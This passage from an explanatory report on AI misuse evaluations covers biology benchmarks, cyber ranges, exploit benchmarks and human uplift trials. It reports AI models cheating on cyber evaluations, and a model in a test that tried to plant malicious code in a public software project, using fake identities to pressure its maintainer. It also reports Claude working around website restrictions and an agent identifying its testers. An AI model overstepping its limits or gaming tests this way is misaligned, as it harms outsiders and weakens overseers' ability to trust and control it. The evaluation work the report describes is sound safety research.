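Every model that gave enough answers to be scored did better than the median expert. On the screening task, only four of the eight models could be scored, because three refused every attempt and a fourth refused 90%. Models scored lowest on that task, which has no published procedure to follow. In a 2025 version of *ABC-Bench*, the best model, Grok 3, averaged 53% across the three tasks, compared with 24% for experts. In the newer version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's three scores average 91%. Changes to the instructions and scoring may account for some of the rise.

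The comparison with people probably makes the models look better than they are. Liu and colleagues made all three tasks programming problems, although many biologists would design DNA fragments by hand or with ordinary design software. The experts had at most five hours per task and got no feedback between tasks. They worked from earlier versions of the instructions, which gave more hints about the biology. Several made coding errors, so their low scores partly reflect their programming.

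Because ABC-Bench gives partial credit, the product of Gemini's three scores (73%) is not its chance of completing the chain. A score of 78% on the screening task could come from ten answers that each met most of the criteria but failed an essential one, in which case none would work. The three tasks also cover only part of the route to a hazardous sequence, and Liu and colleagues present them as a start on a benchmark that could cover more of it.

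Results can also depend on where evaluators divide the chain. In the fragment task, the model receives the DNA sequence it has to divide. The UK AI Security Institute set a broader task, in which models had to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The models had to identify the right sequences, retrieve them from online databases and put them together in a single file. They could retrieve the sequences even when the instructions didn't specify the sequences or where to find them. But they struggled to complete the design, and sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order.

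The models succeeded at retrieval but failed at the complete design, so testing only one of these tasks would not have shown how much help a person could get. The institute thinks AI assistance might still cut the work from weeks to days, because a person who knows the correct order can handle the ordering and leave the searching to the model. These results cover models released up to October 2025, so later models may not fail at the same point.

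### The dispute over relevance

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed this research in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). He says the review is mostly about what these evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. His concern is with what anyone can infer from the scores, not with the researchers, whom he praises highly.

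Ho and Berg point out that written questions don't test the physical skill people acquire by doing experiments, and barely touch on how an attacker would get access to a well-equipped laboratory. They don't consider either objection decisive, because expert virologists don't seem to think physical skill is much more important than other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. The second reason is strong for a trained scientist who works in a laboratory, but much weaker for the lone novice in many threat profiles.

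*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that policymakers shouldn't rely on or require assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour. It recommends more precise threat models, and experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* accepts that capability tests are useful but argues that their results must be converted into risk assessments before they can inform important decisions. It recommends using both national security experts' judgement and numerical estimates to do this, partly because the estimates show which assumptions experts disagree about. In the three-step calculation, for example, two experts could accept the same benchmark score and still differ thirtyfold over the risk because one thinks the third step succeeds 30% of the time and the other 1%.

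The main reply to these criticisms is that an unrealistic test can still be useful while models fail it. In 2023, most models scored below experts on the common biology benchmarks, and a developer could reasonably argue that a model which couldn't answer basic questions was unlikely to guide a novice through an attack. By June 2025, Ho and Berg found that models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. NIST had already warned that tasks simpler than the misuse were often of limited use for chemical and biological risk, because the best models matched experts on them. It made an exception for some tasks, especially designing chemical or biological agents and testing them on a computer.

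High scores on such tests remove one reason for thinking a model safe, though they don't show that it is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. Ho and Berg thought this largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. These views are consistent, because a developer who dismisses high scores on the grounds that the tests are unrealistic can't rely on earlier models' low scores on the same tests, and so needs other evidence of safety.

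A benchmark can also contain useful questions after its average score has stopped being informative. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models but some difficult ones do, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. An average can hide such gains. If a test has 80 easy questions that every model answers correctly and 20 hard ones, a model that goes from 5 to 15 correct answers on the hard questions triples its score on them, but its total rises only from 85% to 95%.

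Evaluators can also build new tests around a specific obstacle to misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents try to recreate specialised biology software from limited information. Some developers withhold details of such software partly to prevent misuse. If agents can rebuild the software anyway, withholding details no longer provides much protection, whether or not the rest of an attack would succeed.

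## Test environments, from question sets to live computer networks

After choosing a task, evaluators must choose where the model will attempt it. For example, to test whether a model can break into a company's network, they can ask it to explain how, give it a computer and a practice target, or have it attack a copy of a real company's systems. Appendix C of the NIST draft lists six kinds of environment, which differ in how much of the misuse evaluators can observe.

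### NIST's six environments

In the question-and-answer environment, the model receives fixed questions and evaluators score its replies. This costs little to run, and every model gets the same questions. But the question writer has already worked out what to ask, which a novice attacker might not manage. The model also receives no feedback on whether its answer would have worked, so evaluators can't see whether it would recover from a mistake.

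Evaluators can let the model use tools when it answers questions, such as Python or specialised biology software. NIST notes that testing with tools may better indicate how a system performs in realistic conditions. The model can check a calculation before answering, but the question is still fixed and the model's answer has no effect on anything.

In a computer environment, the model gets a task, a command line and a text editor, and can act on other machines over a network. Evaluators can follow a long sequence of actions and see how the model responds when one fails. NIST points out that such tests can run automatically and still closely match some real uses. The match is closer for computer crime than for biology, where a computer environment covers only design and planning.

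In tests with human interaction, the model exchanges messages with people. In one of NIST's examples, a biosecurity expert plays a malicious actor, asks a series of questions and grades the replies. Evaluators can see how the model handles follow-up questions and misunderstandings. But an expert knows what to ask, so the conversation may go better than a novice's would, and the test doesn't check whether anyone could carry out the advice.

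In a physical environment, a person follows the model's instructions, or the model controls the equipment itself. This is the most direct test of whether instructions that look right on paper work in a laboratory. Each attempt is slow and expensive, so evaluators can run only a few.

Simulation is a cheaper alternative. NIST suggests a virtual-reality laboratory, or a computer environment in which another AI model plays the human users. A simulation contains only the obstacles its designers thought of, which usually makes it easier than reality. But it can also be harder. In the robot test by Liu and colleagues, the model succeeded more often with the real robot than in simulation.

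The categories overlap. A practice company network, for instance, is both a computer environment and a simulation. Cyber evaluations cover most of the range. Evaluators can make these tests more realistic in small steps because the real targets are also computers.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

The simplest interactive cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, which contain planted flaws and hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a suite of 96 short cyber tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses 70 of them to compare downloadable and closed models. These tasks have four levels of difficulty: 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten.

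No model could complete the expert puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that all leading models have fully solved the basic puzzles since at least February 2026.

UK AISI also uses the suite to estimate a "time horizon" for each model. A model's 80% horizon is the time human experts need to solve puzzles that the model would solve 80% of the time. The institute timed experts on over a third of the puzzles and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

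The puzzles then stopped being hard enough. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a deliberately low limit on computing.

Even the hardest puzzles test isolated skills. It also helps the model to know that a solution exists, because an intruder looking at a real system doesn't know whether there is anything to find or when to give up. Retrieving the hidden text doesn't prove that the model used the intended skill. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

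### Known flaws in real software

Instead of planting a flaw, evaluators can use one already found in real software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on the Mythos models, describes several benchmarks that do this. One of them, CyberGym, has 1,507 past flaws. The model reads a description of each flaw and tries to write code that makes the program crash. The attempt counts only if the same code doesn't crash a version of the program with the flaw fixed, a check meant to confirm that the model used the right flaw.

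ExploitBench measures how far a model can get beyond crashing a program, towards taking control of the machine. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for 16 capabilities. The last is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program on the target. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, ran it in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable downloadable model.

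Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. It earned its entire 32% at earlier stages, so the score does not mean that it could take over a target in about a third of cases. The strongest models achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41 on average. The count of zero matters more than the 32% when judging whether criminals could use Kimi K3 to take control of a browser.

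ExploitGym tests models on 898 software flaws, with the usual security protections switched off, and gives credit only for arbitrary code execution. Its designers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. If the true figure is 65%, a model that scores 30% has succeeded on nearly half of the flaws where success is possible. Epoch AI therefore rescales the scores.

These tests show whether a model can turn a described weakness into a working attack. This is close to the real task for criminals who target firms that are slow to install updates, because descriptions of the flaws are already public. The tests don't measure whether a model can find a flaw nobody has reported, and old flaws may be in its training data. Evaluators can test some of the ability to find flaws by withholding information. OpenAI runs another benchmark, CVE-Bench, without giving the model the flaw's description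 or the program's source code, so the model has to find the weakness before it can exploit it.

### Simulated company networks

A real intrusion usually involves many machines. To test whether models can keep an attack going, UK AISI built cyber ranges, which are practice networks with weaknesses arranged in a sequence. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network without credentials and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

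Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. By May, UK AISI had tested a newer version, which finished in six of ten attempts. By August, UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had finished, the two most reliable in six and seven of ten attempts. The best models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17 and finished once.

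An average number of steps can hide differences between runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, but three of those were complete runs of 32 steps, so the other seven stopped at about step 18 on average. An attacker who wants to lock every machine in a company and demand payment needs a complete run, while one who wants to steal a single file may succeed much earlier.

When a model stops partway, evaluators may not know why. UK AISI notes that the model may lack the skill for the next step or be unable to follow a long plan through. On the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial site, the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the site's ordinary office computers, so its failure showed almost nothing about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts.

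Results also vary from one set of tests to another. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 could sustain an attack across several systems but solved none of the problems in a harder set on vulnerability research. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own test of complete attacks, the newer Claude Mythos 5 finished only 36.7% of its runs. A government that looked only at "The Last Ones" might conclude that the best models could already carry out most network attacks from start to finish.

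UK AISI acknowledges that the ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure that a successful attack is possible. From the April results, UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but UK AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

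Even a small risk of detection could make a large difference over 32 steps. Suppose a model finishes the undefended range 70% of the time, and that in a defended network each step has an independent 5% chance of alerting staff who then shut the intruder out. The model's chance of avoiding them throughout is:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

The model's overall chance of success falls from 70% to about 14%. The 5% is hypothetical, and a model told to stay quiet might do better. But evaluators can't tell careful intruders from clumsy ones if the test doesn't penalize noise.

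How much the lack of defenders matters depends on the attacker and the target. A small firm may have nobody watching its network, so an undefended range could be fairly realistic for a criminal group that targets such firms. But a state team that wants to stay inside a power company's network for months would mainly struggle to avoid detection, which such a range doesn't test. UK AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

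### Real systems

UK AISI has also used models to attack a copy of its own research platform, which wasn't built as a test. The institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes the two-week exercise. The copy had the same defences as the original but held no real data. The exercise assumed an attacker who had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted to reach other people's data.

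The team used the models to review the source code, to probe the system on their own, and to probe it alongside a security researcher who approved each action. Both with and without the researcher, the models found a mistake in the platform's settings that nobody had noticed. Exploiting it took five steps, and one model worked out all of them for less than £150 in computing charges. The code reviews were the least reliable method. They produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many were exaggerated or not exploitable in practice, so a simple count of reports would have wrongly ranked this method first.

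In the same exercise, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the activity by the models working on their own. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials. The published results don't show whether staff would have acted on those alerts in time.

No model could have memorised the answers to this test, because nobody knew them. For the same reason, UK AISI can't say what share of the flaws the models found. The institute then fixed the flaws, so it can't give the next model the same test unless it keeps a copy from before the fixes. A realistic test of this kind gives good evidence that a model can do something, but it is much less useful for measuring how fast models are improving.

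### Reading the jump in Mythos's scores

These differences between tests help explain an argument that began after Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward both in finding flaws and in working out how to exploit them. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks. In June, Epoch AI examined the two abilities separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

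For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The sceptics' comparison had been misleading because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. Newer, less saturated tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a clear gap between the two models.

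Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it turned to real software. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. This is weaker evidence of a leap in capability than it appears, because the amount of searching had also increased. Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for organisations to use the model on their own software. If a company spends three times as much on searching and finds three times as many flaws, its new tool may be no better than the old one.

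Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE says that even some small downloadable models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. This evidence is limited, because recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program. Tests on curl, a widely used library for transferring data, provide stronger evidence. Other AI tools had reportedly already checked its code, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

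Epoch AI reads this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. But a heavily checked program may have so few flaws left that even a much better model would find little. A fairer test would give an old and a new model the same budget and the same unexamined code, then count the flaws each finds that engineers confirm.

Epoch AI concludes that the gain in exploiting flaws was large and the gain in finding them was unclear, apart from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Those two improvements could matter a lot in practice, because skilled people spend time checking reports. They could also help attackers, who would waste less effort on false alarms and minor flaws.

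### When the test reaches the outside world

Unlike question sets, tests in the most realistic environments may themselves do harm. In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), both choices were common practice in such evaluations.

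In ten of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. The actions resulted from the models' behaviour and the institute's test design, and they don't count as misuse because nobody had told the models to take them.

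Some of the design faults would have damaged the measurements even with no outsider involved. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route. One model also left public messages, accounts and files that later models found and used. This meant the runs were not independent, so evaluators couldn't safely treat them as separate evidence of what a model can do.

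Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet during some of them. It eventually identified four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the access was accidental in its own cases and deliberate in UK AISI's. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these and similar incidents shared a lack of monitoring.

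UK AISI has since been building finer controls over what its ranges can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Its staff must now justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. Anthropic went further in October and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

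Cutting off the web protects outsiders, but it also removes tools and information that a real attacker would have, so a model may look weaker than it is. Evaluators can copy some of that material into a closed network, but they have to guess in advance what the model will need. They may also struggle to make the network look real. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent in a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running the experiment, despite measures to prevent this.

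## How trials with human participants are designed

A model can attack a practice network on its own, but in a laboratory a person usually has to do the physical work. How much the model helps depends on what the person asks, whether they can follow the answer, and whether they notice when it is wrong. To measure this, evaluators have to run an uplift trial, which compares how people perform with and without the model.

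Good advice doesn't guarantee better work. In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues had experts rate both the model's instruction and the attack plans that participants wrote. In the chemical part, the instruction matched or exceeded that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in 69% of cases, but participants with the model did not write materially better plans than those with a search engine.

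Bad advice can also hinder a novice more than a question set would show. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and speech often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This confused the volunteers, though a trained biologist would probably have ignored the instruction.

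### Building a trial

Medicine, economics and psychology have long used randomised trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts their practices into 33 guidelines. These cover construct, internal and external validity, and also require that the statistics support the claim and that outsiders can check and repeat the work. Nobody has yet tested whether following the whole set makes AI trials better, but most of the individual practices have a long record in other fields.

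Evaluators need volunteers who resemble the imagined attacker, and NIST suggests measuring their skill with a preliminary test instead of relying on self-reports. In practice, researchers often recruit whoever they can reach. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift trials. The interviewees had mostly recruited participants through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach.

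*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that AI company employees who serve as participants may be more technically skilled than many attackers and may help one another. Volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker would. Evaluators can pay them bonuses for reaching milestones, but bonuses also give participants a reason to cheat.

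In a small trial, random assignment may put most of the experienced AI users in one group. The trial guidelines therefore recommend measuring participants' AI experience and subject knowledge first, then randomising within sets of similar people. If participants work in teams, evaluators should assign each whole team to one group, because members share what they learn. Sharing laboratory equipment causes a related problem, because one person's contaminated workbench can ruin other people's samples.

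The control group usually has the internet but no AI model, as in the computer-based biology trial that Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. This condition is hard to enforce now that search engines show AI-written answers and anyone can open a chatbot at home. Suppose 20% of people would finish a task with search alone and 40% with the model. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model, the control group's success rate becomes:

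0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%

The measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15, which makes the model look safer than it is. To limit cheating, evaluators can supply monitored computers, block AI websites and keep logs. They shouldn't drop participants who cheat from the main analysis, because those people may be unusually determined, and removing them would make the groups different. The guidelines recommend comparing all participants by assigned group, then separately estimating the model's effect on those who actually used it.

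Paskov and colleagues point out that a company may update the model or its safety filters during a trial, so that early and late participants use different products. Evaluators can avoid this by using one version throughout. They should also give both groups similar software apart from the AI, since a well-designed interface could help people even if the model didn't.

Participants may not know how to get the best from a model. Some don't realise that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants should have training or prior experience when a trial is meant to show the most a model can do. But if only the group with the model is trained, the training might also teach them some biology, and evaluators would then count its effect as uplift. Giving both groups the same training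 avoids this. Other participants rely on the model so heavily that they forget they can search the web.

If participants have less time than an attacker would, evaluators can set a smaller task. NIST also advises letting laboratory participants try each task several times, because people usually improve a lot after their first failures. A trial that allows only one attempt may mostly measure how well people avoid beginners' mistakes.

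Evaluators should choose one primary outcome before they see any results. The Los Alamos pilot shows how much this choice can matter. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure in which bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The table gives the groups' scores under four reasonable ways of counting success, calculated from the individual results.

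| Participants who succeeded | With the model | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished on the first attempt, and a laboratory test found the protein | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts, and a laboratory test found the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The model's advantage is two people on the first count and one on each of the others. Even the larger gap is weak evidence, because a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about half the time if the model made no difference. Researchers could make the model look more or less helpful by choosing among these counts afterwards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which the researchers limited this freedom by registering the trial before it began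 and the statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group.

Participants usually know whether they have access to a model, but the people grading their work don't need to. A grader who expects the model to help might grade its users' work more generously. Evaluators can remove identifying details, shuffle the work and check whether graders agree with one another. Graders may still recognise a model's prose, and a fluent plan may seem more complete than it is.

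### How many participants are enough

The trial guidelines recommend planning to detect a modest effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier research gives no better estimate. They also set a strict standard of a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect.

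A trial with two equal groups needs about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard if the effect is 0.4 standard deviations, and about 300 per group if the effect is 0.3. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

A strict significance threshold of 0.005 reduces false alarms but makes real dangers easier to miss. With 100 people per group, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual threshold of 0.05, but only about a 50% chance at 0.005. The stricter threshold is sensible for a company that wants to advertise its model's benefits, but much less so for one that will treat a failure to find uplift as a reason to release the model.

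NIST's advice that the sample should be large enough to rule out an effect of concerning size is better suited to misuse. Evaluators can do this with an equivalence test, which the guidelines suggest considering for claims of little or no effect. Suppose a developer decides beforehand that it can tolerate an uplift of up to 10 percentage points. If the trial's estimate is 4 points, with a confidence interval from −6 to 14, the developer can't rule out an unacceptable uplift. A larger trial with the same estimate and an interval from −1 to 9 would rule it out.

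### Amazon's trial

Amazon's team invited more than 7,000 people to take part in its trial of an unreleased model. Over 2,000 registered, and 527 produced usable plans. Each participant worked on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario, in one of three groups:

- The crossover group spent six hours writing a plan without the model. On a second day they had four hours to revise it with the model.
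- The control-only group wrote a plan without the model and did not return.
- The treatment-only group wrote a plan with the model from the start and did not return.

Gupta and colleagues use these groups to separate two kinds of help. They measure generative uplift, or help in creating a plan, by comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who wrote a plan without the model. They measure revisionist uplift, or help in improving a plan, by comparing the crossover group's second versions with its first versions. The distinction matters because an attacker who already has a rough plan may need different help from one starting from nothing.

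Sixty-seven experts graded the plans. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each one, and another joined if two scores differed by 3 points or more on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points or more on a probability estimate. Graders did not know whether a participant had used the model, and facilitators removed phrases that would have revealed this, such as "the LLM told me". Graders scored each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded, and were told not to mark down short notes that covered the necessary steps.

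For the trial to count as showing material uplift, at least one measure had to pass two tests in both the generative and the revisionist comparison:

- The difference had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction makes each individual test stricter, since someone who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance.
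- The improvement had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, such as 10 percentage points on an estimated probability of success.

The table shows the main results and the number of participants in each group. The group sizes add up to 531, four more than the stated total of 527.

| | Crossover | Control only | Treatment only | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
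| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 26% | No |

Only the radiological part showed confirmed material uplift, which Gupta and colleagues describe as slightly above the threshold. The effect was clearest in the technical quality of plans that participants wrote with the model from the start. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation. In a repeat test under the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

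The strict rule makes the radiological result fairly convincing but the three negative results less reassuring. A model that greatly helped people to create plans but not to revise them would not meet the rule, even though a lone novice would probably start from nothing. Such a split is plausible, because in at least one domain the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. The groups were also fairly small. In the chemical part, 45 people wrote new plans with the model and 92 wrote them without it. With groups of that size, the chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation is a little under 80%, and the correction for multiple comparisons lowers it further.

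The revisionist comparison also can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of extra time. On the second day, the crossover group had the model, but they also had four more hours and a chance to reconsider their work, and no group revised its plans without the model. In the chemical part, the crossover group improved the operational side of its plans, but some or all of that gain might have come from the extra time. The requirement to pass both comparisons stops extra time alone from producing a finding of material uplift, but it would be better to bring the control-only group back for a second day with a search engine.

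Nobody carried out the plans, so the probabilities of success are expert judgements. An expert may overrate a plan that reads well but would fail at a step that requires practical skill.

### When almost everyone scores zero

Reflection, which developed Beam, ran a much smaller trial to help judge the risk of releasing the model's weights. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 20 people with no scientific education and no more than undergraduate-level schooling had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other sources. One expert graded the plans against 14 pass-or-fail criteria, weighted by importance. Part of the score depended on how far through the sequence of stages a plan succeeded.

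Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, so both medians were zero. The mean was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that most people get the lowest possible score. A participant who understood nothing and one who nearly met several criteria could both score zero, so the test can't show whether a model helped one more than the other. The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, in which most people succeed without the model, leaving little room for it to help. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their task was too easy in this way, although experts had helped participants who got stuck. A pilot with a few people can reveal either problem before a full trial.

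Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial had no group with internet access alone, so it couldn't measure uplift over search for either model. But the low scores give the conclusion some support. Nobody can score below zero, so a model can't have raised its users' average score by more than that average. For the ten Beam users, the increase was at most 0.4 points.

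The limit applies only to these ten people, their five hours and this scoring system. If one novice in ten could reach a score like 56 with Beam, a group of ten would include no such person about 35% of the time. The trial therefore can't rule out that Beam would help an unusually capable novice, and it is very little evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3. NIST recommends giving particular attention to high-performing outliers, because a few successful attackers may matter more than the average. Reflection cited the outlier as a reason for caution about the comparison, but a novice who earns more than half the points with Kimi K3 is also a reason to doubt that Kimi K3 offers no material uplift.

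Refusals may also have lowered the scores. In a separate test, Beam refused 63% of requests related to catastrophic biological harm, and the pre-launch version used in the trial may have refused some of the participants' requests too. Zeros caused by refusals would be weak evidence of what Beam could do for someone who had downloaded the weights and removed the refusal behaviour.

The results support the narrower conclusion that most people like these could not write even a partly adequate plan in five hours with either model alone. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small, the results were not statistically significant and the trial included no laboratory work, and it treated the trial as one of several pieces of evidence. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its safety framework means no material increase over comparable downloadable models. The trial's design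 is better suited to that comparison than to a claim about uplift, but ten people per group are too few to settle either.

### One verdict or many measures

Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift researchers should stop looking for a single yes-or-no answer, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and laboratory trials will usually be too small for formal tests of statistical significance. They would instead record a range of details, such as which mistakes participants make, how long each step takes and how participants use the model. They would also divide the task into segments, so that participants who fail one can still attempt the next.

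Their own results show the value of dividing a task into stages. On the first attempt, nearly everyone in both groups completed the first day's work. On the second day, three of five model users succeeded, compared with one of the four remaining participants without the model. A count of who finished the whole task would not show where the model might have helped. A developer needs to know that to decide which answers to restrict. Dividing the task would also have made the Beam trial more informative, because a participant who failed an early stage could still have shown whether the model helped with a later one.

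Differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants and assign them at random, not to abandon statistical tests. Recording many measures also makes a false positive more likely. If a model has no effect and researchers test 20 independent measures at the 5% level, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. A company could then emphasise whichever measures suited it. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that uplift studies don't currently feed into go/no-go decisions, but a company has to make such a decision when it considers releasing a model.

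The trial guidelines call for one primary outcome, chosen in advance, and for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to help explain the result. Researchers base their conclusion on the primary outcome and use the other data for clues about how the model helped and what to test next.

Sample size is harder to agree on. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb based on the attacker's persistence. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the trial should have at least 100 people using the model, so that researchers can observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. A trial of 100 people would still have only about a 63% chance of including at least one such success. About 300 people would raise that to 95%.

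Few developers could run a laboratory trial of that size for every new model. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running one or a few large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find exactly where models help people. Evaluators could then recreate those moments in video, text and audio tests for later models. For example, a test could give the model a recording of a novice stuck at a particular piece of equipment.

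## What the human trials found, and why their results differ

Two early trials using 2023 models found no significant uplift. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly compared with using the internet alone, while RAND found no significant difference between attack plans developed with and without a model.

Models then improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, points out that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't do without it. Two trials published in February 2026 gave novices models from mid-2025, and the results seem to conflict. In one, novices who worked on biology problems at a computer were more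 than three times as accurate with models as without. In the other, which took place in a real laboratory, very few novices completed the main sequence of tasks, with or without models.

### Biology problems at a computer

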